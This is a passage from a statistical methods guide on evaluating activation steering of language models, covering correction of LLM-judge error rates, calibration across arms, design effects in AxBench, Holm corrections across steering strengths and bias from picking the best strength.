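Var(r) ≈ [r′(1 − r′)/n + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / Y²

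n is the number of judged generations in the arm, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labeled refusals and compliant responses in the calibration set. Judging more generations reduces only the first part of the variance. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend uses this variance with small-sample adjustments. They tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 judged responses, 200 calibration labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. For all but a few true rates, intervals around the raw judged rate almost always missed the true rate.

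The number of human labels can easily limit the experiment's power. Suppose people label a separate random sample of 200 responses from each arm, and the experimenter uses each arm's labels to correct that arm's refusal rate. Detecting the 10-point rise then takes about 760 judged generations per arm, whereas an experiment scored entirely by people needs only 197. Without the judge, 200 human labels per arm are enough to detect a difference of 9.9 points, and even unlimited judging can't lower that minimum below about 7.7 points.

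Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another test that compares model answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Using human labels alone works better when the outcome is rare. With the illustrative judge, it gives a more precise estimate whenever the true compliance rate is below about 7.6%, even if judging is free and unlimited.

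The choice of which responses people label also matters. Most responses in this example are refusals, so uncertainty about specificity matters most. Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for dividing the labels gives 4.5 refusals per compliant response in the unsteered arm and 2.5 in the steered arm. Random samples would have ratios of about 9 and 4, which work nearly as well. Labelling 100 refusals and 100 compliant responses per arm would mean the experiment needs about 1,540 judged generations per arm instead of 760. Selecting responses by the judge's label biases the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the analysis reweights to correct for the selection.

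The correction becomes unstable for weak judges because it divides by Y. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, Y is 0.15, and a true difference of 10 points appears as 1.5. Detecting it takes about 17,400 generations per arm even if the error rates are known exactly. If the experimenter estimates those rates from 100 refusals and 100 compliant responses, the 95% confidence interval for Y runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. Dividing 1.5 points by these limits gives corrected differences from about 5 points to more than 100.

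*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average Y of 0.41 when a judge compared pairs of chatbot answers, but only 0.05 when it assessed whether code was correct. Correcting for a Y of 0.05 multiplies both the judged difference and its sampling error by 20. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), other ways of combining human and judge labels have the largest advantage in precision over this correction when Y is small. Related methods can correct numerical scores.

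An experimenter who only needs to know whether a compliance rate exceeds some limit can adjust the limit instead of the measurement. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set and uses them to convert the limit on true compliance into one on judged compliance. With the illustrative judge, a limit of 10% true compliance becomes 13.5% judged compliance.

### Sharing one calibration between two arms

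Human labels are expensive, so an experimenter may label only unsteered responses and apply the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity to both arms. This is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly compliant. Lee and colleagues note that differences in response length or style can violate this assumption, and steering often changes both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the same shortcut with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge read each model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. Shared calibration meant estimating the judge's error rates from Qwen's responses and using them for both models. The table gives the results for biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge.

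| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Shared calibration made the error much worse and produced a high-confidence estimate in the wrong direction. The judge's Y was 0.38 on Qwen's responses but 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate calibration used twice as many labels and removed most of the bias, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from each model's human labels and refines them with the judge, estimated the right direction but too large a difference.

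Checking whether Y differs between the models isn't a reliable way to decide whether they can share a calibration. On mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference in Y included zero, but shared calibration estimated the difference in accuracy at −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. The true difference was 0.3 points.

The two arms of a steering experiment use the same underlying model, so the judge's error rates may differ less than they do between Gemma and Qwen, but if they do differ, the same problem arises. With one calibration for both arms, the specificity in the numerator cancels, and the correction divides the judged difference by Y. A false difference therefore remains. In the earlier example with no true effect, the false difference of 4.5 points becomes 4.5/0.85, or 5.3 points. The division also doesn't recover any power, because it enlarges the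 standard error by the same factor. Calibrating each arm separately corrects the steered rate to (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 10%, which removes the false difference. Schultzberg likewise concludes that labelled samples from both arms make it possible to estimate or bound this kind of bias.

The judge should therefore be calibrated separately in each arm by default, although small calibration sets can easily miss a harmful difference in its accuracy between arms. Distinguishing a specificity of 0.95 from one of 0.90 with 80% power requires 432 human-labelled refusals per arm, more than twice the number of human labels needed to detect the 10-point effect directly. With 100 labelled refusals per arm, the power is about 27%.

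A check that needs fewer labels is to calculate how much worse the judge would have to be on steered text to explain the whole result. With a true refusal rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.90 in both arms, judge errors alone would produce judged rates of 13.5% and 22% if specificity fell from 0.95 on unsteered text to about 0.86 on steered text. Distinguishing these two specificities takes about 150 labelled refusals per arm.

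### The judge check in Genesis Steering

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, steered two eight-billion-parameter models toward and away from refusal. Their judge, gemma-2-27b-it, assigned each response one of four labels: refusal, on-topic compliance, off-topic or gibberish. They used the label the judge gave the highest probability, which removes judge noise but not bias.

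To check the labels, they compared the judge with a second automated scorer, the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The two scorers agreed on 94.9% of 45,200 responses to harmful requests. Because most responses were refusals, a scorer that labelled every response a refusal would still have agreed with the classifier 88.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

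The judge marked 10.0% of the responses as compliance and the classifier marked 11.5% as harmful. The breakdown below follows from these figures and the agreement rate.

| | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: compliance | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Judge: any other label | 3.3% | 86.7% |

If the classifier were always right, the judge's sensitivity would be about 0.71, its specificity 0.98 and its Y 0.69. If the judge were always right, the classifier's sensitivity would be 0.82 and its specificity 0.96. The table can't show which is closer to the truth. If both try to measure the same thing, at least one must be wrong on each response where they disagree, but the table doesn't limit how often both are wrong together. They may also measure different things. The judge's instructions count a response as compliance if it begins to fulfil the request, even partially,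 so a vague answer could be compliant without being harmful.

The comparison on harmless requests has the same weakness. Across 28,400 responses, the judge labelled 46.3% as refusals, while a search for stock phrases such as apologies found refusals in 34.4%. Neither comparison involved human raters, so it is unclear whether the judge overcounted or the search missed refusals in unusual words.

Both agreement rates also pool responses across steering strengths, so a judge could be less accurate on strongly steered text than the rates suggest. There is some reason to suspect this. At one high strength, a separate check for repetition found that 78 of 100 HarmBench responses from Tülu-3-8B, one of the models, had degenerated. The judge labelled 62 of the same 100 as compliance, so at least 40 responses must have been both degenerate and labelled as compliance. These labels aren't necessarily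 wrong, because some of the responses may have begun as real answers before starting to repeat, but responses like these were almost absent at low strengths. Bodin and colleagues' main measure excludes degenerate responses, which removes the most obvious cases.

Counting a prompt as flipped if the judge finds compliance at any tested strength gives it many chances to make a false positive. With twelve strengths, a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, 46% of prompts that never led to compliance would count as flipped. The judge probably repeats errors on similar responses to the same prompt, which would make the real figure lower.

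These doubts matter more when the effect is small. Without steering, Tülu-3-8B complied with 3 of 100 HarmBench requests, according to the judge. With a vector built from all of the researchers' datasets, it complied with 10 at a steering strength of 2 and 38 at a strength of 4. Judge errors alone could explain the rise to 38 only if the judge's specificity fell by about 36 percentage points, which is implausible while the text remains coherent. A fall of about 7 points would explain the rise to 10. The reported standard errors don't cover this possibility because, as Bodin and colleagues acknowledge, they reflect only the choice of prompts, not judge error.

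## AxBench: comparing steering methods across many concepts

The experiments so far each tested a single vector. Researchers who invent a new way of finding vectors want to claim that it generally steers better than another method, and many test this on AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues. Each method produces thousands of scored responses, but the responses are grouped by concept, and a calculation that ignores this grouping greatly overestimates statistical power.

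### How AxBench scores a method

A concept in AxBench is a short description of something that a text can contain, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or terms related to dog training. The descriptions come from a public catalogue for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. Wu and colleagues steered two Gemma 2 models at two layers each and sampled 500 concepts for each of the four combinations of model and layer. Most methods learn a vector for each concept from up to 144 example texts, half of which express the concept.

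To test each vector, AxBench drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of requests to a chatbot, and had the steered model answer each one at 14 steering strengths. It used five instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to evaluate it, because the highest of 14 scores usually overstates how well that strength works. Each method therefore has 2,500 evaluation responses per task.

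The total is the harmonic mean of the three 0–2 ratings, so a single rating of 0 makes the total 0. Suppose a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge gives clear advice on removing red wine from a tablecloth but never mentions the bridge. Its ratings of 0, 2 and 2 have an ordinary average of 1.33, but its AxBench total is 0. A passing mention of the bridge, rated 1, would raise the total to 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 1.5.

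Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 19 give a total of zero, and the rest give 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because every nonzero total is between 1 and 2, the share of a method's responses that scored above zero must lie between half its average and its average. SAEs averaged 0.165 over the four tasks, so at least 83% of their responses scored zero. Prompting, which asks the model in words to include the concept, had the highest average, 0.894, so between 45% and 89% of its responses scored above zero. One method averaged 0.001 on one task, so at most three of its 2,500 responses scored above zero.

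The variances also differ widely between methods. If every non-zero total were 1.5, the standard deviation of a single total would be 0.74 for prompting, 0.47 for SAEs and 0.20 for the weakest method, which averaged 0.026 over the four tasks. An experimenter therefore can't use the same variance to plan every comparison.

### Why 2,500 responses are worth about 833

The five evaluation responses for a concept share a vector, a steering strength and the concept description that the judge uses to score them. If the vector is poor, all five will probably fail. A claim about a steering method covers untested concepts, just as a claim about a vector covers untested prompts. The concept is therefore the unit of replication for a method, meaning that a new experiment would have to sample new concepts.

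The cost of grouping follows from a short calculation. Take the difference between two methods' totals on the same prompt, and let σ² be its variance. Let m be the number of evaluation prompts per concept and ρ the correlation between the differences on two prompts for the same concept. The sum of m differences has a variance made up of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the concept's average difference:

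Var = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

Independent differences would give σ²/m, so grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With five prompts per concept and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the effective sample size is 2,500/3, or about 833. The true standard error is 1.7 times the one calculated by treating the 2,500 responses as independent.

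Adding prompts for the same concepts helps little. Ten evaluation prompts per concept would raise the effective sample size from 833 to 909, and it could not exceed 1,000 however many prompts were added. Doubling the number of concepts instead would raise it to 1,667.

An experimenter can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the differences within each concept and treating those averages as the data. The next table shows what a paired t-test on these averages can detect with 80% power if their standard deviation is 0.5. That standard deviation is illustrative, but two methods that score about as well as SAEs would produce a similar one if their totals were unrelated, every non-zero total were 1.5 and ρ were 0.5.

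| Concepts | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.20 |
| 35 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 |

Treating the 2,500 responses as independent would suggest that the full benchmark can detect a difference of 0.036.

By this standard, AxBench can separate most of its methods but not all. Wu and colleagues conclude that difference-in-means vectors, the kind that Izawa and colleagues used, significantly outperform SAEs, particularly in earlier layers. In the two models, the lead is 0.12 and 0.13 at the earlier layer, well above 0.06, but only 0.03 and 0.02 at the later layer. The researchers had the resources to test full finetuning, which retrains all of a model's weights, on only 20 concepts. On one task it scored 0.714 and LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute, scored 0.641, but 20 concepts are far too few to show that a gap of this size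 is real.

AxBench also reports the share of concepts on which a method beats SAEs, counting a tie as half a win. Difference-in-means vectors scored 52.2% at the later layer of the larger model. With 500 concepts, the standard error of this share can be as large as 2.2 percentage points, though many ties would make it smaller.

### One vector, one procedure or a family of methods

What an experimenter must resample depends on the claim.

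| Claim | What a replication would draw afresh |
|---|---|
| This vector makes the model mention the bridge | Prompts and generations |
| This training procedure finds better vectors than that one | Concepts and training runs, as well as prompts and generations |
| This family of methods is better than that one | Methods, as well as everything above |

The formulas for single-vector experiments apply to a claim about one vector, and a thousand prompts for a single concept would be a good design for testing it. The same data would be almost useless for comparing training procedures, because the vector might be unusually good or bad compared with others produced by the same procedure.

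In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of luck directly. They built SteerScope, a set of 15 measures covering the intended effect of steering, its side effects and its dependence on training data, and applied it to 23 methods using AxBench's concepts. For one measure, they trained each method five times per concept, on different sets of 24 examples, and calculated how much the improvement in the AxBench total varied across the five runs. They used the same 20 prompts every time and switched off random sampling in the steered model so that generation noise would not add to the variation.

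Most methods train separately for each concept, so a test on 500 concepts already includes the random variation from 500 training runs. HyperSteer trains a single network once, on all the concepts together, and that network produces every vector. An unlucky training run could lower its scores on all 500 concepts at once, and the variation in scores between concepts would not reveal this. Testing the HyperSteer method, rather than a single trained network, would require training the network several times.

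Claims about families of methods rest on much smaller numbers. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods that extract a direction without optimisation generally have a worse trade-off between intended effect and side effects than methods that learn an intervention. SteerScope includes eight methods that extract a direction, nine that optimise an intervention directly, and two that use a shared network like HyperSteer's. Testing more concepts would make each method's score more precise but wouldn't add any methods. The researchers also chose the methods to cover different mechanisms, so the methods aren't a random sample of their families. A claim about language models in general would need more models too, because SteerScope and AxBench both use two sizes of Gemma 2.

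### How later studies reuse the protocol

Three studies from 2026 use AxBench's scoring but differ in what they sample. SteerScope keeps the 500 concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that removes directions from a vector if other concepts also vary along them. It tests the method on 50 concepts, 35 of which involve neither code nor mathematics. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, in place of the catalogue's descriptions of SAE features.

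| Study | Concepts | Prompts per concept | Choice of strength | Intervals for steering scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 500, or 50 for costly measures | 10 | One per method, using the evaluation prompts | Bootstrap over concepts |
| Xenos and colleagues | 50 | 10 | Highest score for each concept | None in the main table |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Up to 50 per forum | 20 | Cross-validation for each concept | Non-parametric bootstrap |

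A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. Yang and colleagues resampled whole concepts 5,000 times, keeping each concept's data at all strengths together, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated results. Resampling individual responses would have treated them as independent and made this range too narrow.

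They caution that the intervals don't capture uncertainty from training seeds or from further generation and judging. This seems to understate what the intervals cover, because the spread between concepts already includes noise that affects each concept separately. The intervals do miss errors common to all concepts, such as those from HyperSteer's single training run or from a systematic bias in the judge.

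Another of their intervals shows why it matters what a study resamples. To check whether prompting's good result depended on weighting eleven side effects equally, they tried a million random weightings. On the smaller model, in 99.83% of the weightings (interval 99.83% to 99.84%), no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling weightings, so its narrowness is not evidence that the result would hold for other concepts.

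In the study by Xenos and colleagues, the new method beat the strongest rival steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 on each of three models. These leads exceed 0.20, the smallest difference detectable with 50 concepts under the illustrative assumptions. A smaller experiment varied the number of other concepts used to build the filter. Averaged over five random draws of those concepts, the score was 0.811 with ten and peaked at 0.814 with twenty. The experiment used ten prompts for each of 20 test concepts, and the 0.003 difference would result if two responses in a thousand rose from 0 to 1.5. The standard errors reflect variation between draws of filter concepts but not the choice of test concepts, which stayed the same.

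Xenos and colleagues also had people rate 296 responses generated with five methods for 60 prompts, six for each of ten concepts. With a correlation of 0.5 within concepts, the design effect is 3.5, so the 60 prompts provide as much information as about 17 independent ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose each strength by repeatedly dividing the 20 prompts into a part for selection and a part for evaluation, and averaging the results. Repetition reduces the influence of any one division but adds no prompts or concepts. (They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues say that they chose it separately for each concept.)

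The main finding was that SAEs scored close to LoRA, but the SAE scores come from the new tags and the LoRA scores from AxBench's original concepts, so the comparison isn't paired. The tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels don't fully explain the result, because SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept rating when both used the tags. Running LoRA on the same tags would show how it compares with SAEs.

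A similar difficulty arises in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which kept only features that, when amplified, make the model more likely to produce the words associated with them. On one task, the strictest filter raised the SAE average from 0.293 to 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602. But LoRA's average covers all 500 concepts, including those the filter removed, and LoRA might also score higher on the concepts that remain. A paired comparison would score every method on the retained concepts, with the number of concepts reported.

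Differences in implementation can be larger than sampling error. On another task, Arad and colleagues' SAEs averaged 0.387 before filtering, while Wu and colleagues' averaged 0.140. This gap of about 0.25 is roughly four times the smallest difference detectable with 500 concepts, so researchers should compare a new method with baselines they have run themselves.

### Calculating power by simulation

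The formulas assume that average differences follow a bell curve. This is reasonable for 500 concepts but can fail for 35, especially when most totals are zero. As a simplified example, suppose that a method either works on a concept or doesn't, that method A works on 20% of concepts and method B on 5%, independently of each other, and that an experimenter tests both on 35 concepts.

The formula for paired labels gives a power of about 50%, but the exact version of McNemar's test has a power of 32%. That test uses only the concepts on which one method works and the other fails. There are about eight of these on average, and with exactly eight, the result is significant only if the same method works on all of them. The less strict mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, has a power of 44%.

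Exact calculations become impractical when each concept has five prompts and each prompt has five possible totals. A simulation can handle this case:

1. Draw whole concepts at random from a pilot, with replacement, until there are as many as the planned experiment will have. Keep all of a concept's totals for both methods together.
2. For each concept, swap the two methods' totals with a probability of one half. This removes any average difference while preserving the zeros and the correlation between prompts.
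3. Add the effect to be detected by changing some of one method's zeros to 1.5. An effect of 0.06 requires changing about 4% of its responses.
4. Average the differences within each concept and apply the planned test.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.

The third step can't add 0.06 to every total, because no AxBench response can score 0.06 or 1.56. It also requires deciding where the improvement occurs. Changing all five responses for a few concepts represents a method that works on more concepts, while changing isolated responses represents one that works slightly more often on many. The average effect is the same, but changing all the responses for a few concepts makes concepts differ more and usually lowers the power.

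Running the simulation without the third step checks the test itself, which should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2 percentage points, not counting any error from the pilot. A pilot with few concepts may contain no rare successes, in which case the resampled data won't contain any either.

An experimenter without pilot data can draw each concept's success rate from a beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, the average success rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation between prompts for the same concept is 1/(a + b + 1). Parameters of 0.11 and 0.89 give an average of 11% and a correlation of 0.5, which would suit a method that performs about as well as SAEs did in AxBench. Most concepts then have a success rate near 0, and a few have a rate near 1.

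### Intervals and tests with fewer than 100 items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used simulations to find which statistical methods work for 15 to 100 items. The data were yes-or-no labels, continuous scores and five-point ratings. Some came from artificial distributions, including ones with many zeros, and some from random subsets of real benchmark results. Because the true values were known, Arawjo could count how often each kind of 95% interval contained them. The free software package evalstats implements the paper's recommendations and chooses a method to suit the data.

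For the difference between two conditions on the same items, the recommended interval for yes-or-no data is the Bonett-Price interval, which adjusts the usual formula for small samples. For continuous scores, it is a t interval calculated on a transformed scale that respects the score's limits, and for five-point ratings, it is a Bayesian interval. AxBench's concept averages are most like continuous scores. The recommended tests are the mid-p version of McNemar's test for yes-or-no data and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for numerical scores. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, and its standard form discards differences of exactly zero. In AxBench, it would therefore ignore every concept on which both methods fail completely, and its result may disagree with an interval for the average difference.

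Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases, and for paired yes-or-no data no version reached the intended 95% coverage, even with 100 items. A version that adds a little random noise to each draw did reach 95% for continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sample grew.

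The bootstrap fails, for example, when a sample contains no successes. If a method works on 5% of concepts, an experimenter who tests 20 has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. Every bootstrap resample of those 20 zeros is also all zeros, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval, which evalstats uses for a single proportion, would run from 0 to 16%.

This warning does not apply to SteerScope's intervals for 500 concepts. However, five of its eleven side-effect measures use only 50 concepts, and its full-finetuning baseline uses 20, so the intervals for these may well be too narrow.

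Comparing many methods also produces false positives. SteerScope's 23 methods form 253 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, about 13 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level on any one measure. The simplest corrections are stricter than necessary when all methods are tested on the same items. Arawjo found that the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons, performed well, but recommends it only for 30 or more items because it is unstable with fewer.

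With fewer than 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics. For a claim about a steering method, each concept counts as one item. The human study by Xenos and colleagues would pass this limit if each of its 60 prompts were entered as a separate item, but not if the averages for its ten concepts were entered instead.

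## Testing several steering strengths against random directions

A steering vector may do nothing at a low strength and ruin the text at a high one, so experimenters usually try several strengths. Many also steer in a random direction, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general. Each extra strength tested adds another chance of a false positive, and a single random direction may not be typical of random directions. An experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises both problems.

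### Social events in OLMo's stories

The experiment used the prompt "Write a long story" and steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, toward or away from social events, which change the relations between characters. The steering vector came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the next event will be social. The four conditions were no steering, adding the vector, subtracting it, and adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to it. The six strengths ranged from 1 to 32 standard deviations of the model's activations along the vector's direction. With 100 random seeds per condition at each strength, the experiment produced 2,400 stories.

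A language model, gpt-6-sol, annotated these stories rather than rating them. It identified the main events in each story and labelled each event as social or not, without being told the condition. The outcome is the share of a story's events that are social, and a story with no events scores zero. The calculations and the risk of differential error are the same as for a judge's score. People checked the model's labels on 30 unsteered stories (Cohen's kappa for the social label was 0.76) but did not check any steered stories.

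All 2,400 stories answer the same prompt, so the sample size is one prompt (n = 1). Each seed gives another generation from that prompt, so the results describe the effect on that prompt alone.

The table gives differences from no steering in percentage points, with adjusted p-values in brackets. The first four figures for the random direction were calculated by subtraction, using the published comparisons.

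| Strength | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.36 (.645) | +1.13 (.645) | +1.55 |
| 2 | +1.58 (.498) | −2.36 (.465) | −1.95 |
| 4 | +5.85 (.055) | −5.62 (.055) | −2.75 |
| 8 | +3.60 (.153) | −13.69 (<.001) | −3.05 |
| 16 | +17.13 (<.001) | −24.36 (<.001) | −6.58 |
| 32 | +26.07 (<.001) | −32.70 (<.001) | −7.81 |

Both directions clearly worked at strengths 16 and 32. Strength 4 is harder to interpret because the 95% intervals, 0.84 to 10.95 and −10.47 to −0.68, exclude zero, but both adjusted p-values are .0549, just above the usual .05 threshold.

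### Holm's correction

The adjustment is Holm's correction, which limits the probability of even one false positive in a family of m tests to 5%. It works as follows:

1. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with .05/m. If it is larger than that, stop and call nothing significant.
3. Otherwise, compare the next with .05/(m − 1), then the next with .05/(m − 2), and so on. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

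To see why this works, suppose that m₀ of the m tests have a true effect of zero. When the procedure first reaches one of these, it has passed at most m − m₀ other tests, so the limit is at most .05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ p-values falls below .05/m₀ is at most 5%.

An adjusted p-value is the original multiplied by the divisor at its step, or the previous adjusted value if that is larger. This is why the two adjusted values at strength 4 are identical. The smaller original p-value must have been about .0274, which doubles to .0549, and the other test received the same adjusted value. Since .0274 is above .025, the procedure stopped at the first step. If the smaller p-value had been .025, the threshold for the other test would have been .05.

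Jung and colleagues applied the correction to the two tests within each strength but not across strengths, and they call the whole sweep descriptive. If the six strengths gave independent results and the vector did nothing, the probability of at least one false positive in the sweep would be about 26%. Correcting for all 12 tests together would not change which comparisons are significant here, because the five with p-values below .001 would remain significant.

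Correction does make small effects harder to detect. An experimenter should usually plan for the first step of Holm's procedure, which is the same as the Bonferroni correction (dividing the significance level by the number of tests). For six tests the level is .0083, and the corresponding z value rises from 1.96 to 2.64. The number of observations grows with the square of the summed z values:

(2.64 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.54

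Six tests therefore require about 54% more observations than one test to reach the same power. The next table applies this increase to the OLMo experiment, where most of the published intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 25 points for paired differences.

| Tests in the family | Extra observations | Detectable with 100 seeds | Seeds needed to detect 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7.0 points | 136 |
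| 2 | 21% | 7.7 points | 165 |
| 6 | 54% | 8.7 points | 210 |
| 12 | 75% | 9.3 points | 239 |

The experiment was thus too small to detect reliably an effect like the one it observed at strength 4.

Correcting for a large family of tests causes a further problem when p-values come from resampling. In another part of their study, Jung and colleagues corrected for 1,300 tests, using 10,000 resamples for each. The smallest p-value that 10,000 resamples can produce is about .0001, but the correction's first significance threshold was .000038, so no result could have been significant. They noticed this and reported those comparisons as descriptive.

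### One trend test in place of six

If the effect is expected to grow with steering strength, a single test of the trend avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons. One version multiplies the six differences from no steering by weights of 1 to 6, adds the products and divides the sum by its standard error. The experimenter has to fix the weights before seeing the results, ideally in a written analysis plan.

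Suppose the true effect grows by the same amount each time the strength doubles, and the estimates at different strengths are independent. With 100 seeds and a standard error of 2.5 points at each strength, the trend test has 80% power if the effect at the highest strength is about 4.4 points. Testing each strength separately at the Bonferroni level, and counting a significant result at any strength as a success, requires an effect of about 6.8 points at the highest strength for the same power.

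The low strengths in OLMo show how a trend test can help. Adding the vector had no significant effect at strength 1, 2, 4 or 8, but all four differences were positive. With weights of 1 to 4, the weighted sum of the differences is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about .006 if the four estimates are independent. This is only an illustration, because the test and the strengths were picked after the results were known. A significant trend also doesn't identify which strengths work.

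A linear trend test fails when the effect rises and then falls as steering strength increases. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a model toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Trait scores typically rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined, while coherence kept falling. For most personas the slope over the whole range was negative, so the test could make a vector appear to suppress a trait it brings out at moderate strengths.

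Broken text can also produce a strong trend that has nothing to do with the trait. Before the main experiment, Jung and colleagues ran a 30-seed pilot on OLMo and Gemma-4-31B-it. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered Gemma story was degenerate and contained no events. Adding the vector and subtracting it therefore lowered the social share by the same amount, 23.67 points at strength 16 and 26.46 at strength 32. Separate trend tests would suggest that both directions reduce social events. Testing the difference between adding and subtracting would avoid this error, because the difference is zero at those two strengths.

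The strengths tested can also miss the range where steering changes the output but leaves it coherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses were coherent at strength 1, but only one met the study's criterion for misalignment. At strength 3, 63 responses were coherent, and at strength 5 only four were. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that there is little theory about how effects depend on strength, so experimenters can't choose the range from a formula. It is safer to run a pilot to find the strength at which coherence begins to fail, then run the trend test only below that strength.

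### Why the best strength looks better than it is

Many studies report only the strength with the highest score, and that score is biased upward. Suppose a vector has no effect at any of six strengths, and the six estimates are independent. Each estimate is as likely to be above zero as below it, so the probability that the largest is positive is 63 in 64. If the estimates are normally distributed, the largest averages about 1.27 standard errors above zero. With the OLMo experiment's standard error of 2.5 points, the vector would appear, on average, to have an effect of about 3.2 points at its best strength.

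The bias grows slowly with the number of strengths, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.63 for twelve. If all the strengths share one unsteered arm, their errors are correlated, and the bias for six strengths drops to about 0.90 standard errors. The bias also shrinks when one strength is truly far better than the rest, because the experimenter would choose it regardless of noise.

Choosing results by their significance has a similar effect. In the OLMo pilot, adding the vector at strength 4 raised the social share by 12.31 points, which was statistically significant, but with 100 seeds the difference was 5.85. The larger sample reuses the 30 pilot seeds. Jung and colleagues say matching seeds doesn't guarantee identical stories, but if those 30 seeds did produce the same stories both times, the other 70 averaged about 3.1 points. The pilot was also the reason they chose OLMo over Gemma,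 so a cleaner design would have used new seeds throughout.

The usual remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and estimate its effect on another, as AxBench does with its instructions. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the estimate for the chosen strength is unbiased. The second set also requires only one test, so there is no need to correct for multiple comparisons.

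Choosing the strength on a small, separate set of prompts can save a lot of computation if prompts are easy to obtain. Testing six strengths and an unsteered arm on 100 prompts takes 700 generations and, with a standard deviation of 25 points, detects a difference of 8.7 points at the Bonferroni level. Choosing the strength on 30 prompts takes 210 generations. The remaining 490 are enough to compare the chosen strength with no steering on 245 new prompts, which detects a difference of 4.5 points. Thirty prompts may be too few to identify the best strength, but strengths that are hard to tell apart with 30 prompts often have similar effects, so choosing the wrong one may make little difference.

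### Random directions as a sample

The random direction in OLMo changed the social share by −6.58 points at strength 16 (95% interval −11.16 to −1.92) and by −7.81 points at strength 32 (−12.85 to −2.66). This affects any comparison that uses it as the baseline. At strength 4, adding the vector beat the random direction by 8.60 points (adjusted p = .0016), but 2.75 of those points came from the fall in the random arm, and the vector didn't significantly beat no steering.

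With 100 seeds, the experiment measured the effect of this one direction fairly well, but another random direction might have raised the share or left it unchanged. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction can't characterise the others. An experiment needs several random directions for the same reason it needs several prompts. Suppose the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the random arm has 100 stories. If all 100 use the same direction, the estimate of the average effect of random directions has a standard error of 5.6 points. Using 20 directions for five stories each reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

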